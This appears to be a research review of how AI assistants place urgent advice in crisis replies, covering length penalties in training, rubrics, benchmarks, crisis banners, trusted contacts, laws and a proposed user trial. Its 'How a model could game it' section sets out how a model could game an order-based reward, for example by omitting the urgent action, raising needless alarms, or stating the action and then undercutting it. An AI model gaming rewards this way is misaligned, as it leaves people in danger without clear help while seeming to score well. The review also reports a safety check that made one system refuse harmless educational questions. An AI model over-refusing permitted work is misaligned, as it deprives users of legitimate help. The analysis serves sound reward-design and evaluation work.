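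The adjustment comes from *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026). In that paper's tests, ordinary training raised one model's average reply from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With the adjustment, the average was 1,178, and the model's benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. But when Weng and colleagues used the adjustment to cut length by about a third, two other models kept only 75.5% and 70.2% of the quality they had gained from training.

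Their own method first decides which replies to encourage based on quality alone. It then gives a bonus to any encouraged reply that is shorter than the average encouraged reply, so length can never cause an encouraged reply to be discouraged. At a similar cut in length, the models kept 102.0% and 98.4% of their gains. However, the lengths include the model's hidden reasoning, so the text users see may have shrunk by a different amount.

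This method would not help the daughter unless the quality score also rewarded replies for putting the ambulance first. Replies A and C have the same length, so neither would earn a bonus, and training would still discourage B because the judge rated it below average.

Training may also have side effects. After penalising length, Lamparth and colleagues found overconfidence and errors that did not appear when they ran the same training without the penalty. They also surveyed 30 published attempts to remove such biases, but none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed the bias without creating another. They recommend measuring several properties of the trained model's own replies. For crisis replies, these should include firmness, warmth and safety-netting.

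### Rubrics that shorten replies

Rubrics can encourage long replies, as the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues showed, but they don't have to. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) condenses thousands of criteria from physicians into 29 reusable ones. A model selects the relevant criteria for each message, about 11 or 12 on average. A reply earns 1 point for each desirable criterion it meets and loses 1 for each undesirable one, and the reward is the average.

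| Training | Average answer length |
|---|---|
| Original model | 683 tokens |
| Five fixed general criteria | 601 tokens |
| Physicians' own rubrics | 425 tokens |
| Health-SCORE | 364 tokens |

When Yang and colleagues scored the trained models with physicians' rubrics, training with Health-SCORE also produced better answers than training with the fixed criteria. One of the 29 criteria is that a reply should not be long, redundant or full of jargon. That criterion can't be the only cause of the shorter answers, because training on the physicians' own rubrics also shortened them considerably.

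Another criterion is whether the reply conveys high risk and implies urgent action. It has the same weight as brevity, so a concise reply that doesn't convey the urgency can score as well as a wordy one that does. No criterion covers the order of information. The training messages were also about health records and similar data, so the 364-token figure reflects tasks such as writing up a consultation, not conversations with frightened people.

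In one of their examples, a user asked for a clinical note about a child with an ear infection. The original model invented examination findings and scored −0.25, while the trained model wrote a much shorter, accurate note and scored 0.82. The shorter note also left out the line "Seek immediate care if symptoms worsen or new concerning signs develop". The user hadn't supplied that advice, so leaving it out was correct. But if the model also left such advice out of a reply to a worried parent at home, the parent wouldn't be told when to seek immediate care.

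### What may be cut and what may not

Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, tried to protect the important content explicitly. MDIA is a medical system from the company TietAI in which several AI agents research, draft and check an answer. It relies on written instructions rather than further training, but a developer could turn the same instructions into a rubric. Cruz and Rey-Blanco tested it on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 requests from clinicians, and compared scores by length.

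| Length of reply | Average score |
|---|---|
| Under 2,000 characters (about 330 words) | 0.47 |
| 2,000 to 3,000 characters | 0.68 |
| 4,000 to 5,000 characters | 0.71 |

The paper attributes the shortest replies' low score to missing clinical details. Beyond 5,000 characters, the benchmark's deduction for length outweighed any gain. The table doesn't show that a frightened person needs more than 330 words. The users were clinicians, and Replies A, B and C would all fall into the shortest length group. Some short replies may also have scored badly for other reasons, such as needless refusals.

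The remedy was a limit of 3,000 characters and the rule "Cut verbosity, never content". The system could remove introductions, linking phrases and headings that covered only one sentence, but it had to keep drug names and doses, score thresholds, time limits, warning signs and the list of possible diagnoses. Average length fell from 4,383 characters to 2,789, and the score rose from 0.617 to 0.627, a change within the margin of error.

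The replies may nevertheless have lost something useful. Under the benchmark's rules, cutting that many characters should have raised the score by about 0.047, but the score rose by only 0.011. If the published scores include the deduction for length, as the paper implies, the score before that deduction fell by about 0.036. With a second AI judge, the score fell from 0.677 to 0.659, although a footnote in the paper describes this as a rise.

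The list of protected content would have to be different for someone in danger. It should include the urgent action, the number to call, any time limit, and the changes that mean the reader should seek help sooner. Possible diagnoses are useful to a clinician, but protecting them in a reply to the daughter would keep the sentence about heartburn, which should be cut.

### An illustrative reward for order

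The following formula is an illustration, and nobody has trained a model with it:

reward = Q − U × (W ÷ 100 + K ÷ 2).

Q is quality from 0 to 10, judged without regard to order. U is 1 if the situation is urgent and 0 if it isn't. W is the number of words before the urgent action, and every 100 words subtract 1 point. K is the number of competing actions, meaning steps the reader might take before the urgent one or instead of it, and each subtracts half a point.

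Reply A mentions the ambulance after 209 words and includes two competing actions, sitting down and answering questions about medicines. Replies B and C each mention it after four words, and we assume they include no competing actions.

| Reply | Quality only | With a charge for total length | With the charges for order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| B | 7.0 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| C | 8.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
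| Average | 7.7 | 5.3 | 6.6 |

Training on the last column would encourage B and C and discourage A. C scores highest because its extra explanation raises quality without delaying the instruction. This fits the evidence from emergency alerts. With these penalties, A could beat B only if its quality were more than 3 points higher.

The formula's weights are guesses, and one set won't suit every crisis. A sentence that names the danger before the urgent action probably shouldn't lower the reply's score, since readers of long alerts were confused when instructions came first. For suicidal distress, the formula might allow a kind opening of 40 or 50 words without penalty. When the assistant lacks the facts to judge the risk, the urgent action may be to ask a question, and the formula should reward asking it early.

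A clinician has to determine U by reading the user's message before the assistant replies. Two failures at MDIA show that applying a rule too broadly can lower scores. Cruz and Rey-Blanco had a safety check for dangerous combinations of drugs and conditions. When they extended it from writing tasks to every kind of request, the score fell by 13.8 points in a trial of 50 cases, because the system began refusing harmless educational questions. Later they told the system to use a two-part template whenever a request contained little information. Scores rose by 12.3 points in emergency medicine and 22.3 in surgery but fell by 22.0 in rheumatology, and the overall score dropped, although a trial on 50 cases had predicted an improvement.

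### How a model could game it

A model can most easily avoid the penalty for words that come before the advice to call an ambulance by leaving that advice out. The formula therefore needs a large fixed penalty, say 10 points, for any reply in an urgent case that omits the action.

That charge creates the opposite temptation. An assistant that isn't sure whether a case is urgent can protect itself by opening every reply with an alarm. Suppose that a needless alarm costs c points and the chance of an emergency is p. By the same reasoning as for the decision to call an ambulance, raising the alarm pays whenever

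p > c ÷ (c + 10).

If c is zero, raising the alarm always increases the expected reward. If c is 1, it does so only when the chance of an emergency is above about 9%. The earlier threshold of about 2% would require a c of 0.2, which is so small on a ten-point scale that ordinary inconsistency in the judge's quality scores could hide it. The developer would need many non-emergencies in the training data and should count needless alarms separately.

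A reply that states the urgent action first and then undermines it is harder to catch. For example, a reply might begin "Call an ambulance now", continue "but this is usually heartburn, so see how he feels first", and then repeat most of Reply A's explanation. The second half of that sentence cancels the first. But no words come before the urgent action, so if the judge still gives the reply a quality of 8 and counts one competing action, it scores 7.5, which is better than Reply B. A stricter judge would treat the action as missing if anything later in the reply weakened or postponed it. It would also have to reject a hedged opening such as "you could call an ambulance", because the formula measures where the action appears, not how firmly it is stated.

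The penalty for competing actions could also do harm, because an assistant could lower K by deleting advice to unlock the front door or to watch for changes while waiting. Neither step competes with the call, so the judge should count only steps that a reader might take before the call or instead of it. An assistant might also put several steps in one sentence, so the judge should count actions rather than sentences.

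These checks add computation to the reward and give the judge more chances to be wrong. It would be easier to start with pairs of replies that are equal in length, because they need no weights or word counts. The assistant could still learn to open every reply with an urgent warning, unless some pairs concern mild problems and have the calm version marked as preferred.

### Stated policy and measured results

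OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians who have reviewed over 700,000 sample replies. Among other things, they identify where a reply should be clearer about next steps or should "more directly encourage someone to seek medical care". Their comments become rubrics. The stated policy is to make advice firmer where needed, but it includes no rule that the next step should come first.

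The company also reports that, across 3,500 reviews, physicians found that GPT-5.5 Instant missed fewer warning signs or referrals than older models, and fewer than physicians who had unlimited time to write their replies. This comparison covers whether the advice was included, but the post doesn't report how early it appeared or how many other steps surrounded it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) has the clearest statement on brevity. This system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a model, warns that unnecessarily long replies can be less useful, and it adjusts its health scores for length. On HealthBench, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 1,514 characters per reply (about 250 words), compared with 1,922 (about 320 words) for GPT-5.5 Instant. Even before the length adjustment, it scored higher, at 52.1 compared with 50.9. So a model in everyday use can give replies about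 a fifth shorter and still satisfy more of what physicians ask for. On clinicians' requests, however, the new model's replies were slightly longer than before.

Under the same document's policy for teenagers, the model should encourage contact with parents, teachers, counsellors or other trusted people when it recognises that a teenager may need support. The document refers to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models' behaviour, for the principles behind this policy. The published tests for teenagers measure whether replies stay within the safety standards for that age group, not whether a frightened teenager would notice the suggestion to talk to someone.

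To test how its models handle self-harm, OpenAI simulated long conversations with difficult users and measured the share of each model's messages that complied with OpenAI's safety policies. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than GPT-5.5 Instant. However, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried GPT-5.6 Sol with real users, and said it would investigate the difference. A message can pass the test even if it mentions a crisis line only in its last sentence.

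## Can a hotline banner or button do the job instead of the text?

Companies can also put a crisis line in a banner or button outside the reply, so that a long reply can't push it down the page. But software still has to detect the danger, and many people who see a crisis number don't use it. In one trial, adding a few sentences that answered people's reasons for not calling increased the reported use of crisis services. Two later studies of the same idea had disappointing results.

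### Banners and redirects

Saltz and Leibowicz compared what AI companies had published about their crisis measures by February 2026. Anthropic runs a classifier that detects suicide or self-harm in messages and triggers a crisis banner in Claude. Google's Gemini redirects the user to crisis resources instead of continuing the conversation when a message very probably concerns self-harm. Meta gives developers who build on its Llama models tools for blocking replies or showing banners, but the developers decide whether to use them. OpenAI relies more on the reply itself, which offers grounding exercises and crisis lines. As far as Saltz and Leibowicz knew, no company connected people at risk of self-harm directly to a human helper.

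A banner has advantages over a sentence in a reply. Designers can test its wording in advance, and it can stay on the screen when the model's latest message leaves out the crisis line. It could also help when there is no reply. In *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People*, Hepburn tried a suicidal message on an early 2025 version of Claude and received only a notice that the account had reached its message limit.

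The main weakness of a banner is that its trigger can be unreliable. ChatGPT Health's banner appeared with little regard to the level of danger, and a person whose message doesn't trigger a banner has only the text to rely on. The banner and the text can also give conflicting instructions, for instance when the banner gives a number to call but the reply opens with a breathing exercise.

### Trusted contacts

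OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 2026) announced an optional feature that lets an adult nominate a friend, relative or carer as a trusted contact. The contact has to accept the invitation. If automated systems and trained reviewers find signs of a serious suicide risk, ChatGPT may notify the contact and encourage them to check in. The contact doesn't receive the conversation, according to OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact*. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* warns that the feature is not an emergency service.

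Many users may not know the feature exists. The reporter for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) used ChatGPT but had never seen it mentioned, nor had her editor or several other users she asked. A colleague then opened a new account, and nothing during the set-up mentioned the feature. When the colleague asked about it aloud, ChatGPT suggested she might be thinking of another app, and didn't confirm that the feature existed until she corrected it.

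OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact didn't yet work in voice conversations, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to a distressed user who is typing. The company reported good adoption but gave no numbers. NPR's check involved only a handful of people, so it can't show how many users have missed the feature.

A suggestion to choose a contact comes late if it is made during the crisis, because the user must then find a setting, pick someone and wait for them to accept. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that ideally everyone would get the offer before an emergency. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside thought the steps were simple but might be harder for someone very upset to follow. In her organisation's focus groups, people with experience of suicidal thoughts wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

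Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, doubted that a chatbot's nudge would persuade people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts, since they often believe they are a burden to others. The feature also carries a risk for people with a violent partner, because a partner who controls the phone could name himself as the contact and would then receive the notification.

### Do people use a referral once they see it?

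Search engines have shown crisis numbers for more than a decade, and some social networks do the same, but there is little evidence about what people do after seeing them. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* describes a system in which more than 1,300 search terms, including slang and deliberate misspellings, bring up a panel of links to crisis lines and other resources. In *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*, Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) observe that little research has examined whether young people use the hotlines that platforms show them automatically.

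The best evidence comes from Koko, an app where users describe stressful situations and reply to each other. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, studied 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis. All of them saw a list of crisis services, and about half, chosen at random, also received a further intervention.

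The app asked this half how likely they were to try the services. Only 21.8% answered "very likely", and they received no further messages. The others saw a menu of reasons for not calling and could tap one to read a reply of two or three sentences. For instance, a user who feared a visit from the police could read that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

Five hours later, Koko asked both groups whether they had used any of the services. Among the 652 people who answered, 48.9% of those offered the extra messages said they had, compared with 39.8% of those who saw only the list. If everyone who didn't answer is counted as not having used a service, the figures are 20.5% and 16.1%. That is one more person using a crisis service for every 11 offered the extra messages among those who answered, or one for every 23 when everyone is counted.

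Extra text seems to have helped in this trial, but it came after the list of services, so people who were ready to call didn't have to read it. It is less clear that the answers to people's worries were what helped, because which reasons users explored, and how many, had no detectable relation to whether they used a service. Asking users how likely they were to call may have prompted some of them to do so. The results are also self-reported, and Morris co-founded Koko.

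The trial didn't cover people whom the software missed. In tests, Koko's classifier caught 64% of crisis posts. If a banner had the same sensitivity, 36 of every 100 people in crisis would never see it. If 39.8% of those 36 would have used a service, the missed detections would mean about 14 fewer uses, while the extra messages would add about six among the other 64. On these assumptions, improving detection could increase service use more than improving the wording.

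A Dutch trial inspired by Koko, *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024), measured clicks instead of relying on people's reports. The trial recruited people who had just scored high on a self-test for suicidal thoughts on the national helpline's website but didn't expect to contact the helpline. Everyone chose a reason for their reluctance. One group then read a message tailored to that reason, with quotations from counsellors and a person who had sought help, and the other read the site's usual advice. At the end, each person saw two buttons, "exit" and "helpline".

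Of those who finished, 33.1% in the tailored group pressed the helpline button, compared with 35.7% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who had read the tailored message rated themselves slightly more likely to make contact later, but the researchers couldn't check whether they did.

The buttons themselves may partly explain why people used the contact link, since a plain choice between two buttons is hard to overlook. Normally, fewer than 10% of people who take the self-test go on to the contact page. In the trial, 266 of the 1,222 people who entered (22%) used the link, even counting everyone who dropped out as a refusal, and all of them had started out reluctant. However, the trial didn't compare the buttons with the normal page, and people who volunteer for a study may be more open to help.

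The most discouraging result comes from *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024), which adapted Koko's method for a two-week phone study of 74 American adults with recent suicidal thoughts. ResourceBot started whenever someone rated their intent to kill themselves above 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. It started 221 times, for 36 people, who opened and submitted it 87% of the time. In the 165 follow-up surveys they completed about an hour later, nobody reported using a crisis service.

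The small sample and low intent in some cases may explain part of this. Many participants also already believed that crisis lines were unhelpful. At the start of the study, 49 of the 74 gave "they would not help" as a reason for not using one, and the 25 who had called one rated its helpfulness at 1.12 out of 5 on average.

ResourceBot also ordered its information poorly. Before giving any number, it asked people to confirm that they were in distress and then whether they preferred to call or text. People opened it 192 times but got past both questions only 100 times, mostly because they skipped one. This is direct evidence that putting steps before urgent information makes suicidal readers drop out before they reach it, even though participants could find crisis numbers elsewhere in the app.

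The reasons people gave for not calling varied a good deal between the three studies.

| Who answered | Most common reason | Next most common |
|---|---|---|
| Koko users unlikely to use the services | "I just want to chat" (53.1%) | Didn't want the police called (42.5%) |
| Dutch self-test users | Problems not serious enough (27.1%) | The helpline can't help (20.6%) |
| ResourceBot users | It won't help (45%) | Can handle it alone (32%) |

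No single sentence on a banner could answer all of these, and a banner can't ask which one applies, as an assistant can. One of OpenAI's help pages already has suitable answers, covering what to expect from a crisis line, whether it works and what to do if the line is busy. But a person who has just decided not to call is unlikely to look for a separate page.

A button that only dials a phone number would also suit just a minority of users. ResourceBot users chose text services 81 times and phone services 19 times. Among the Koko users who received the extra messages and answered the follow-up, 18.5% had used a text line and 5.2% a suicide hotline.

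### When a bare number feels like dismissal

Clinicians dislike replies that make a crisis line prominent by removing everything else. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard, told Hepburn that chatbots usually answered a suicidal message with, in effect, "Don't talk to me, go somewhere else". The physician Ateev Mehrotra complained that chatbots "put it right back on the person", according to Coast Reporter's *Study says AI chatbots inconsistent in handling suicide-related queries*.

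Some clinical research supports the complaint. In a warm handoff, a clinician personally connects the patient with the next source of care, and Saltz and Leibowicz cite a finding that this works significantly better than an electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. An assistant can't introduce someone to a colleague in person, but it can help them work out what to write to the crisis line.

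Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, looked for a subtler kind of dismissal. Forty-three therapists and trainees played fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model released in 2025. The clients revealed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt, one per message. After each reply, the participants marked whether the model named the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, gave a specific resource and invited the client to keep talking.

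The model nearly always showed empathy and recommended some kind of support. It gave a specific resource in 41% of the 829 replies but invited the client to continue in only 14%. Invitations also became rarer as the client disclosed more. For a message about past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% at the first turn to 0.8% at the seventh. *New Sentio Research*, a summary by Sentio University, one of the institutions behind the study, argues that this withdrawal may feel like rejection to someone who turned to a chatbot to escape stigma.

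No one in this study was in crisis, so it can't show how a real user would feel. The study tested one model and five of the 5,040 possible orders of the risk factors, and each therapist judged replies to messages they had written themselves. The model named the risk better as disclosures accumulated, so it didn't withdraw in every respect.

An invitation to keep talking takes fewer than ten words and can be missing from a reply of any length, so these findings aren't a reason to write long replies. But an invitation can also compete with the referral. Over half of the reluctant Koko users said they just wanted to chat, and an assistant that offers unlimited conversation makes it easier to put off the call. It seems better to invite the person to keep writing while they contact someone, so that the conversation supports the call.

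### A short reply that does both

Two sample replies in the primer by Saltz and Leibowicz show how companies say too little or too much. One is a single-sentence refusal followed by a link. The other is kind, but takes 47 words to reach "call or text 988", then lists three more services and three kinds of people to talk to. It also introduces the number with "If you are in immediate danger". Many of the Dutch participants thought their problems weren't serious enough for a helpline, and such readers might well decide this doesn't apply to them.

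Suppose that someone in the United States writes late at night that they want to die and are afraid of what they might do. A reply could be:

> I'm so glad you told me. Please call or text 988 now. It's free and open all night, and you can start with the words you just sent me. If you have hurt yourself or are about to, call 911 instead. You can keep writing to me while you wait. Is anyone with you?

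This reply is 54 words long and takes about 14 seconds to read. The instruction starts at word 7, after a kind sentence that takes a second and a half to read. The reply suggests that the person reuse their own words, so they don't have to work out how to begin. The sentence about 911 is safety-netting, and the last two keep the conversation open.

The rest can go in the second message, which should depend on the person's answer. If they are afraid of the police, the assistant can explain how rarely crisis lines send them. If they can't speak aloud, it can tell them that texting is enough. If they have tried a crisis line and found it useless, repeating the number is unlikely to help, so the assistant could suggest contacting a particular friend or a way to get through the next hour. Coppersmith and colleagues also recommend offering coping skills along with hotlines.

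Nobody has tested this reply. A banner showing the same number, with one button to call and one to text, could reinforce it by repeating the instruction without adding a new choice.

### What the law requires

The first American laws on companion chatbots, systems built to keep up a human-like relationship with the user, require a referral to crisis services but let the company choose its form. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including a notification that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and a similar notification. It is less clear whether either law covers a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

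As enacted, neither law specifies how prominent the referral must be or how early it must appear. California's SB 243 does require a "clear and conspicuous" notice that the chatbot is artificial where a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, but it sets no such standard for the crisis referral. A hotline number at the end of a 700-word reply would therefore seem to comply.

Illinois, by contrast, has prohibited AI from providing mental health services, as Judd and colleagues note. A company worried about such a ban might prefer a bare referral to a warmer reply that could look like therapy. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* warns that legal requirements may contradict one another or lack evidence. California could gather some of that evidence. From July 2027, operators there must report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous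 year, though the law doesn't require them to find out how many people used one.

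## How can one test whether readers find the urgent action and follow it?

Some benchmarks deduct points for length, and several can detect a missing urgent action. No published benchmark seems to measure how early the action appears or whether a reader finds it. Researchers could compute the action's position from replies they already have. Testing whether readers find the action and follow it requires a trial with people, which would need about 356 participants for each version of the reply to detect a useful improvement.

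### What a length deduction measures

HealthBench Professional, the set of clinicians' requests on which Cruz and Rey-Blanco tested their system, has an exact rule for length. A reply of 2,000 characters (about 330 words) keeps its score. On a scale from 0 to 1, each further character costs 0.0000294. An earlier GPT-5.6 system card from OpenAI gives the same rate as 1.47 points per 500 characters on a scale from 0 to 100, so

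adjusted score = raw score − 0.00294 × (characters − 2,000).

GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the models in that document, had a raw score of 62.4, and its replies averaged 3,618 characters. Subtracting about 4.8 points for the 1,618 characters over 2,000 gives 57.6. The published figure is 57.7, presumably because of rounding.

OpenAI set the rate by running several of its models at different verbosity settings and estimating how much their scores rose with length. The deduction therefore reflects the points that extra text tends to earn under the rubric, not how much that text hinders a reader.

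The correction for length can be large. On HealthBench, the rate is 2.99 points per 500 characters. GPT-5.1's replies averaged 4,222 characters, so the correction lowered its score from 64.2, the highest of the eight models in the earlier document, to 50.9, the lowest.

Replies under 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate. At six characters a word, Replies A and C in the chest-pain example have 1,800 characters each, and Reply B has 720. On HealthBench Professional, B would gain 3.8 points, while A and C would each gain 0.6, although only C opens by telling the reader to call an ambulance. Adding 500 characters of sympathy and possible causes would lower the score by 1.47 points wherever they appeared. Placed before the instruction, they would delay the reader by about 21 seconds, but placed after it, they need not cause any delay.

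### When length stands in for completeness

A link between length and score doesn't prove that length itself raises the score. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had models answer 24 open questions from Taiwanese national examinations and then mark the answers, mostly against a detailed rubric. Among answers to the same question, the typical rank correlation between length and score was 0.60 to 0.74 for each of the six judging models.

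Lin concludes that this apparently strong length bias reflects completeness, because the answer that meets more of the criteria is usually both longer and better. Claude Sonnet 5's answers were about 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's but earned almost the same average, 0.875 of full marks against 0.868. Luna's average rose from 0.790 to 0.934 with more reasoning effort, while its answers stayed about the same length.

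The comparison covers only two model families, so it can't fully rule out a bonus for length. Sonnet 5 might have written weaker answers but gained marks for the extra text. No human examiner marked the answers.

Lin also removed the detailed criteria on half of the questions but kept any official answer, and the judges remained as consistent as before (a reliability of 0.888, where 1 is perfect). When Lin removed the official answers too, reliability fell to 0.628 and the judges marked more generously. Anyone using an AI judge to test crisis replies should therefore probably give it the urgent action for each case, instead of having it work that out from the conversation.

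A bonus for brevity could also hide a dangerous mistake. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, describe a scoring system that prevents this. A reply with any safety-critical error scores zero, and the length adjustment cannot change that. Any other reply scores

S − 0.0000575 × (L − L₀), with a minimum of 0,

where S is the share of available points it earned, L is its length in characters and L₀ is a typical length for that kind of task. For laboratory reports L₀ is 1,730, so a reply that earned 0.60 with 2,730 characters ends up with 0.54. A reply of 730 characters with the same raw score gets 0.66 if it is safe and zero if it is not.

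Zhao and colleagues estimated the rate by asking two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers. They point out that these instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their length. When they applied the adjustment to all ten models in their study, the ranking on laboratory reports did not change.

The benchmark consists of examination-style questions, clinical cases and laboratory reports in Chinese, so it provides little evidence about frightened people. Most of its safety-critical errors are mistakes in what a reply states, such as altering a test result or misusing a threshold, so a version for crisis replies would also have to count leaving out the urgent action as an error. It would need a very reliable judge, because wrongly flagging one such error removes all of a reply's points.

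### What VERA-MH measures

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated test of how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. A language model plays the user, following 100 invented profiles, of which 30 are at high risk, 30 at medium, 30 at low and 10 at none. The recommended test has two conversations per profile, each with at most 30 turns.

Another model then judges each conversation by answering up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, starting with those about the most serious failures. It rates the chatbot on detecting the risk, asking about it, guiding the person to human help, being supportive and keeping within the limits of an AI. The rating for each is best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm or not relevant.

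Bentley, Belli and colleagues, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, compared an earlier version of the test with the ratings of six clinicians, three of whom rated each of 90 simulated conversations. Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and agreement between the AI judge and the clinicians' majority view was 0.81. But the four models tested as judges caught only 77% to 85% of the behaviour that the majority considered highly harmful. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and had trained together on the rubric, so outside clinicians might agree less.

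VERA-MH rates chatbots partly on how they present help. Failing to give a crisis service when the person needs one counts as high potential for harm. Giving resources in an "overwhelming, nondigestible, or poorly targeted way" counts as suboptimal, the middle rating, with low potential for harm. A reply that put a crisis line at word 700, among ten other suggestions, would probably be rated suboptimal at worst, even if the reader never saw the line.

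Long replies seem hard to assess, even for clinicians. In practice rounds, the clinicians agreed less about chatbots whose replies were longer and covered more topics. They also disagreed more about guidance to human help than about the five dimensions overall (34% of comparisons against 25%). They were trained professionals with a structured form and plenty of time, so a distressed reader may well find it harder to work out the advice in such a reply.

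VERA-MH also excludes everything outside the text, including pop-ups and buttons. A company that relies on a crisis banner could score badly even though its users see a crisis line number, and the test can't show whether the banner works.

### Measures of order

Four measures would fill part of the gap. Each applies to cases where a clinician has already decided what the reader should do next.

- Delay is the number of words before the urgent action, as in the illustrative reward for order.
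- Competition is the number of competing actions, also as in that reward.
- Firmness runs from 0 to 3. A command with a time ("call an ambulance now") scores 3, a plain command 2, and a suggestion or question 1. A reply without the action scores 0.
- The ten-second test shows a person the reply for ten seconds, hides it and asks what they would do next. The result is the share of people who give the right action.

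Someone reading at 238 words a minute gets through about 40 words in ten seconds. Nobody has tested these invented replies, so the last row of the table is a prediction for a reader who starts at the top.

| Measure | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Words before the urgent action | 209 | 4 |
| Competing actions | 2 | 0 |
| Firmness | 2 | 3 |
| Urgent action within the first 40 words | no | yes |

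After ten seconds, a reader of A would still be reading the sympathy and possible causes, while a reader of B would have finished the instruction after two seconds. People who skim may do better with A than these times suggest, so the test needs real people and the app's actual formatting.

Software could compute the first three measures for thousands of replies. An AI judge would quote the sentence that contains the urgent action, and ordinary code would count the words before it, because a language model might miscount. Researchers could apply this to replies they have already stored from *DistressBench* or CARE-Bench.

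To avoid misleading results, researchers shouldn't count "Call an ambulance if it gets worse" as the urgent action when the father already needs one. Replies that omit the action have no delay to measure, so researchers should report them separately. The right next step may also be a question, as it was for the dizzy user. Researchers should apply the same measures to mild cases, to count the replies that open with a needless alarm.

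The test must also include the whole conversation. Cruz and Rey-Blanco found that the standard software for HealthBench Professional passed only the user's last message to the system under test, although 115 of the 525 cases had earlier messages. When they passed the full conversation, their system's score rose from 0.610 to 0.660. If the daughter mentions the chest pressure first and then asks whether her father should lie down, a test that drops her first message can't show whether the assistant would have recognised the emergency.

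The computed measures are of little use unless they predict what people do. A good first study would run the ten-second test on a few hundred varied replies and check whether delay, competition and firmness explain the results. If a large bold instruction at word 150 does as well as a plain one at word 5, counting words is the wrong measure.

### The missing trial

The ten-second test shows whether people notice an instruction, but not whether they follow it. Finding out whether they follow it requires a trial that words the same advice in different ways and records what people do.

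Each participant plays the daughter on their own phone. Her message is already on the screen, and the assistant's reply appears below it. Every 20 seconds she gets a short update that her father looks worse. Five buttons stay visible throughout: call an ambulance, ring the doctor, look after him at home, ask the assistant another question, and search the web. The last two return more text while the clock keeps running, so pressing either one counts as milling.

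The reply varies in three ways:

- it has 120 words or 300;
- the urgent action is in the opening sentence or four-fifths of the way through;
- it says "Call an ambulance now" or "You might want to consider calling an ambulance".

This makes eight versions, and each participant sees one at random. All eight contain the same facts and the same two less urgent steps, such as sitting down and finding his medicines. The long versions explain each fact more fully but add no new ones, so that length does not change the number of competing actions. When the instruction to call an ambulance comes late, someone reading at a steady pace reaches it after about 24 seconds in the short reply and 60 seconds in the long one.

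Unlike the alert experiments, the trial should give people no extra reason to read to the end, so it would have no quiz and no minimum time on the page. Participants would earn a bonus for the right action, shrinking with every second they took, and nothing for the wrong one. Some would have to receive a mild case, in which looking after the father at home is right. Otherwise, everyone could earn the bonus by always pressing the ambulance button.

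The main result would be the share of people who press that button within two minutes. A calm reader can finish even the 300-word reply in about 76 seconds, so lack of reading time alone would rarely explain a failure to press it. The trial would also record the delay in seconds. People who never call should count as having the longest delay. If researchers excluded them, a reply that hesitant readers ignored could appear to work faster than one that persuaded them to call after a delay.

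A test that used only chest pain might be too easy, because many people would call an ambulance whatever the reply said. The wording would be more likely to affect what people do if the test also included less familiar emergencies, such as a sudden severe headache or a worsening asthma attack. Each person should face only one emergency, because after the first they would know what to look for.

### How many people it would take

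Suppose that 60% of readers call in time with one version, and that an improvement to 70% would be worth detecting. The usual standards are a 5% risk of a false alarm when the versions are equally good, and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. These correspond to the multipliers 1.96 and 0.84. The number needed for each version is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

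where p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.70 and p̄ is their average, 0.65. The first square root is √0.455, or 0.6745, and the second is √0.45, or 0.6708. So

n = (1.322 + 0.563)² ÷ 0.01 ≈ 356.

Comparing two versions therefore takes 712 people. Researchers could use the same 712 for all three questions in the design above, with 89 people reading each of the eight versions. To test position, they would compare the 356 who saw the action early with the 356 who saw it late. They would then regroup the same people by the reply's length, and again by its firmness.

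This design needs fewer people only when researchers are estimating average effects. To learn whether length matters when the action comes first (the difference between Replies B and C), they would have to leave out everyone who saw the action late. They would then need 356 people for each length among the early versions, or 1,424 in total once the late versions are included. To test whether putting the action late does 10 points more harm in a long reply than in a short one, they would need about 2,850.

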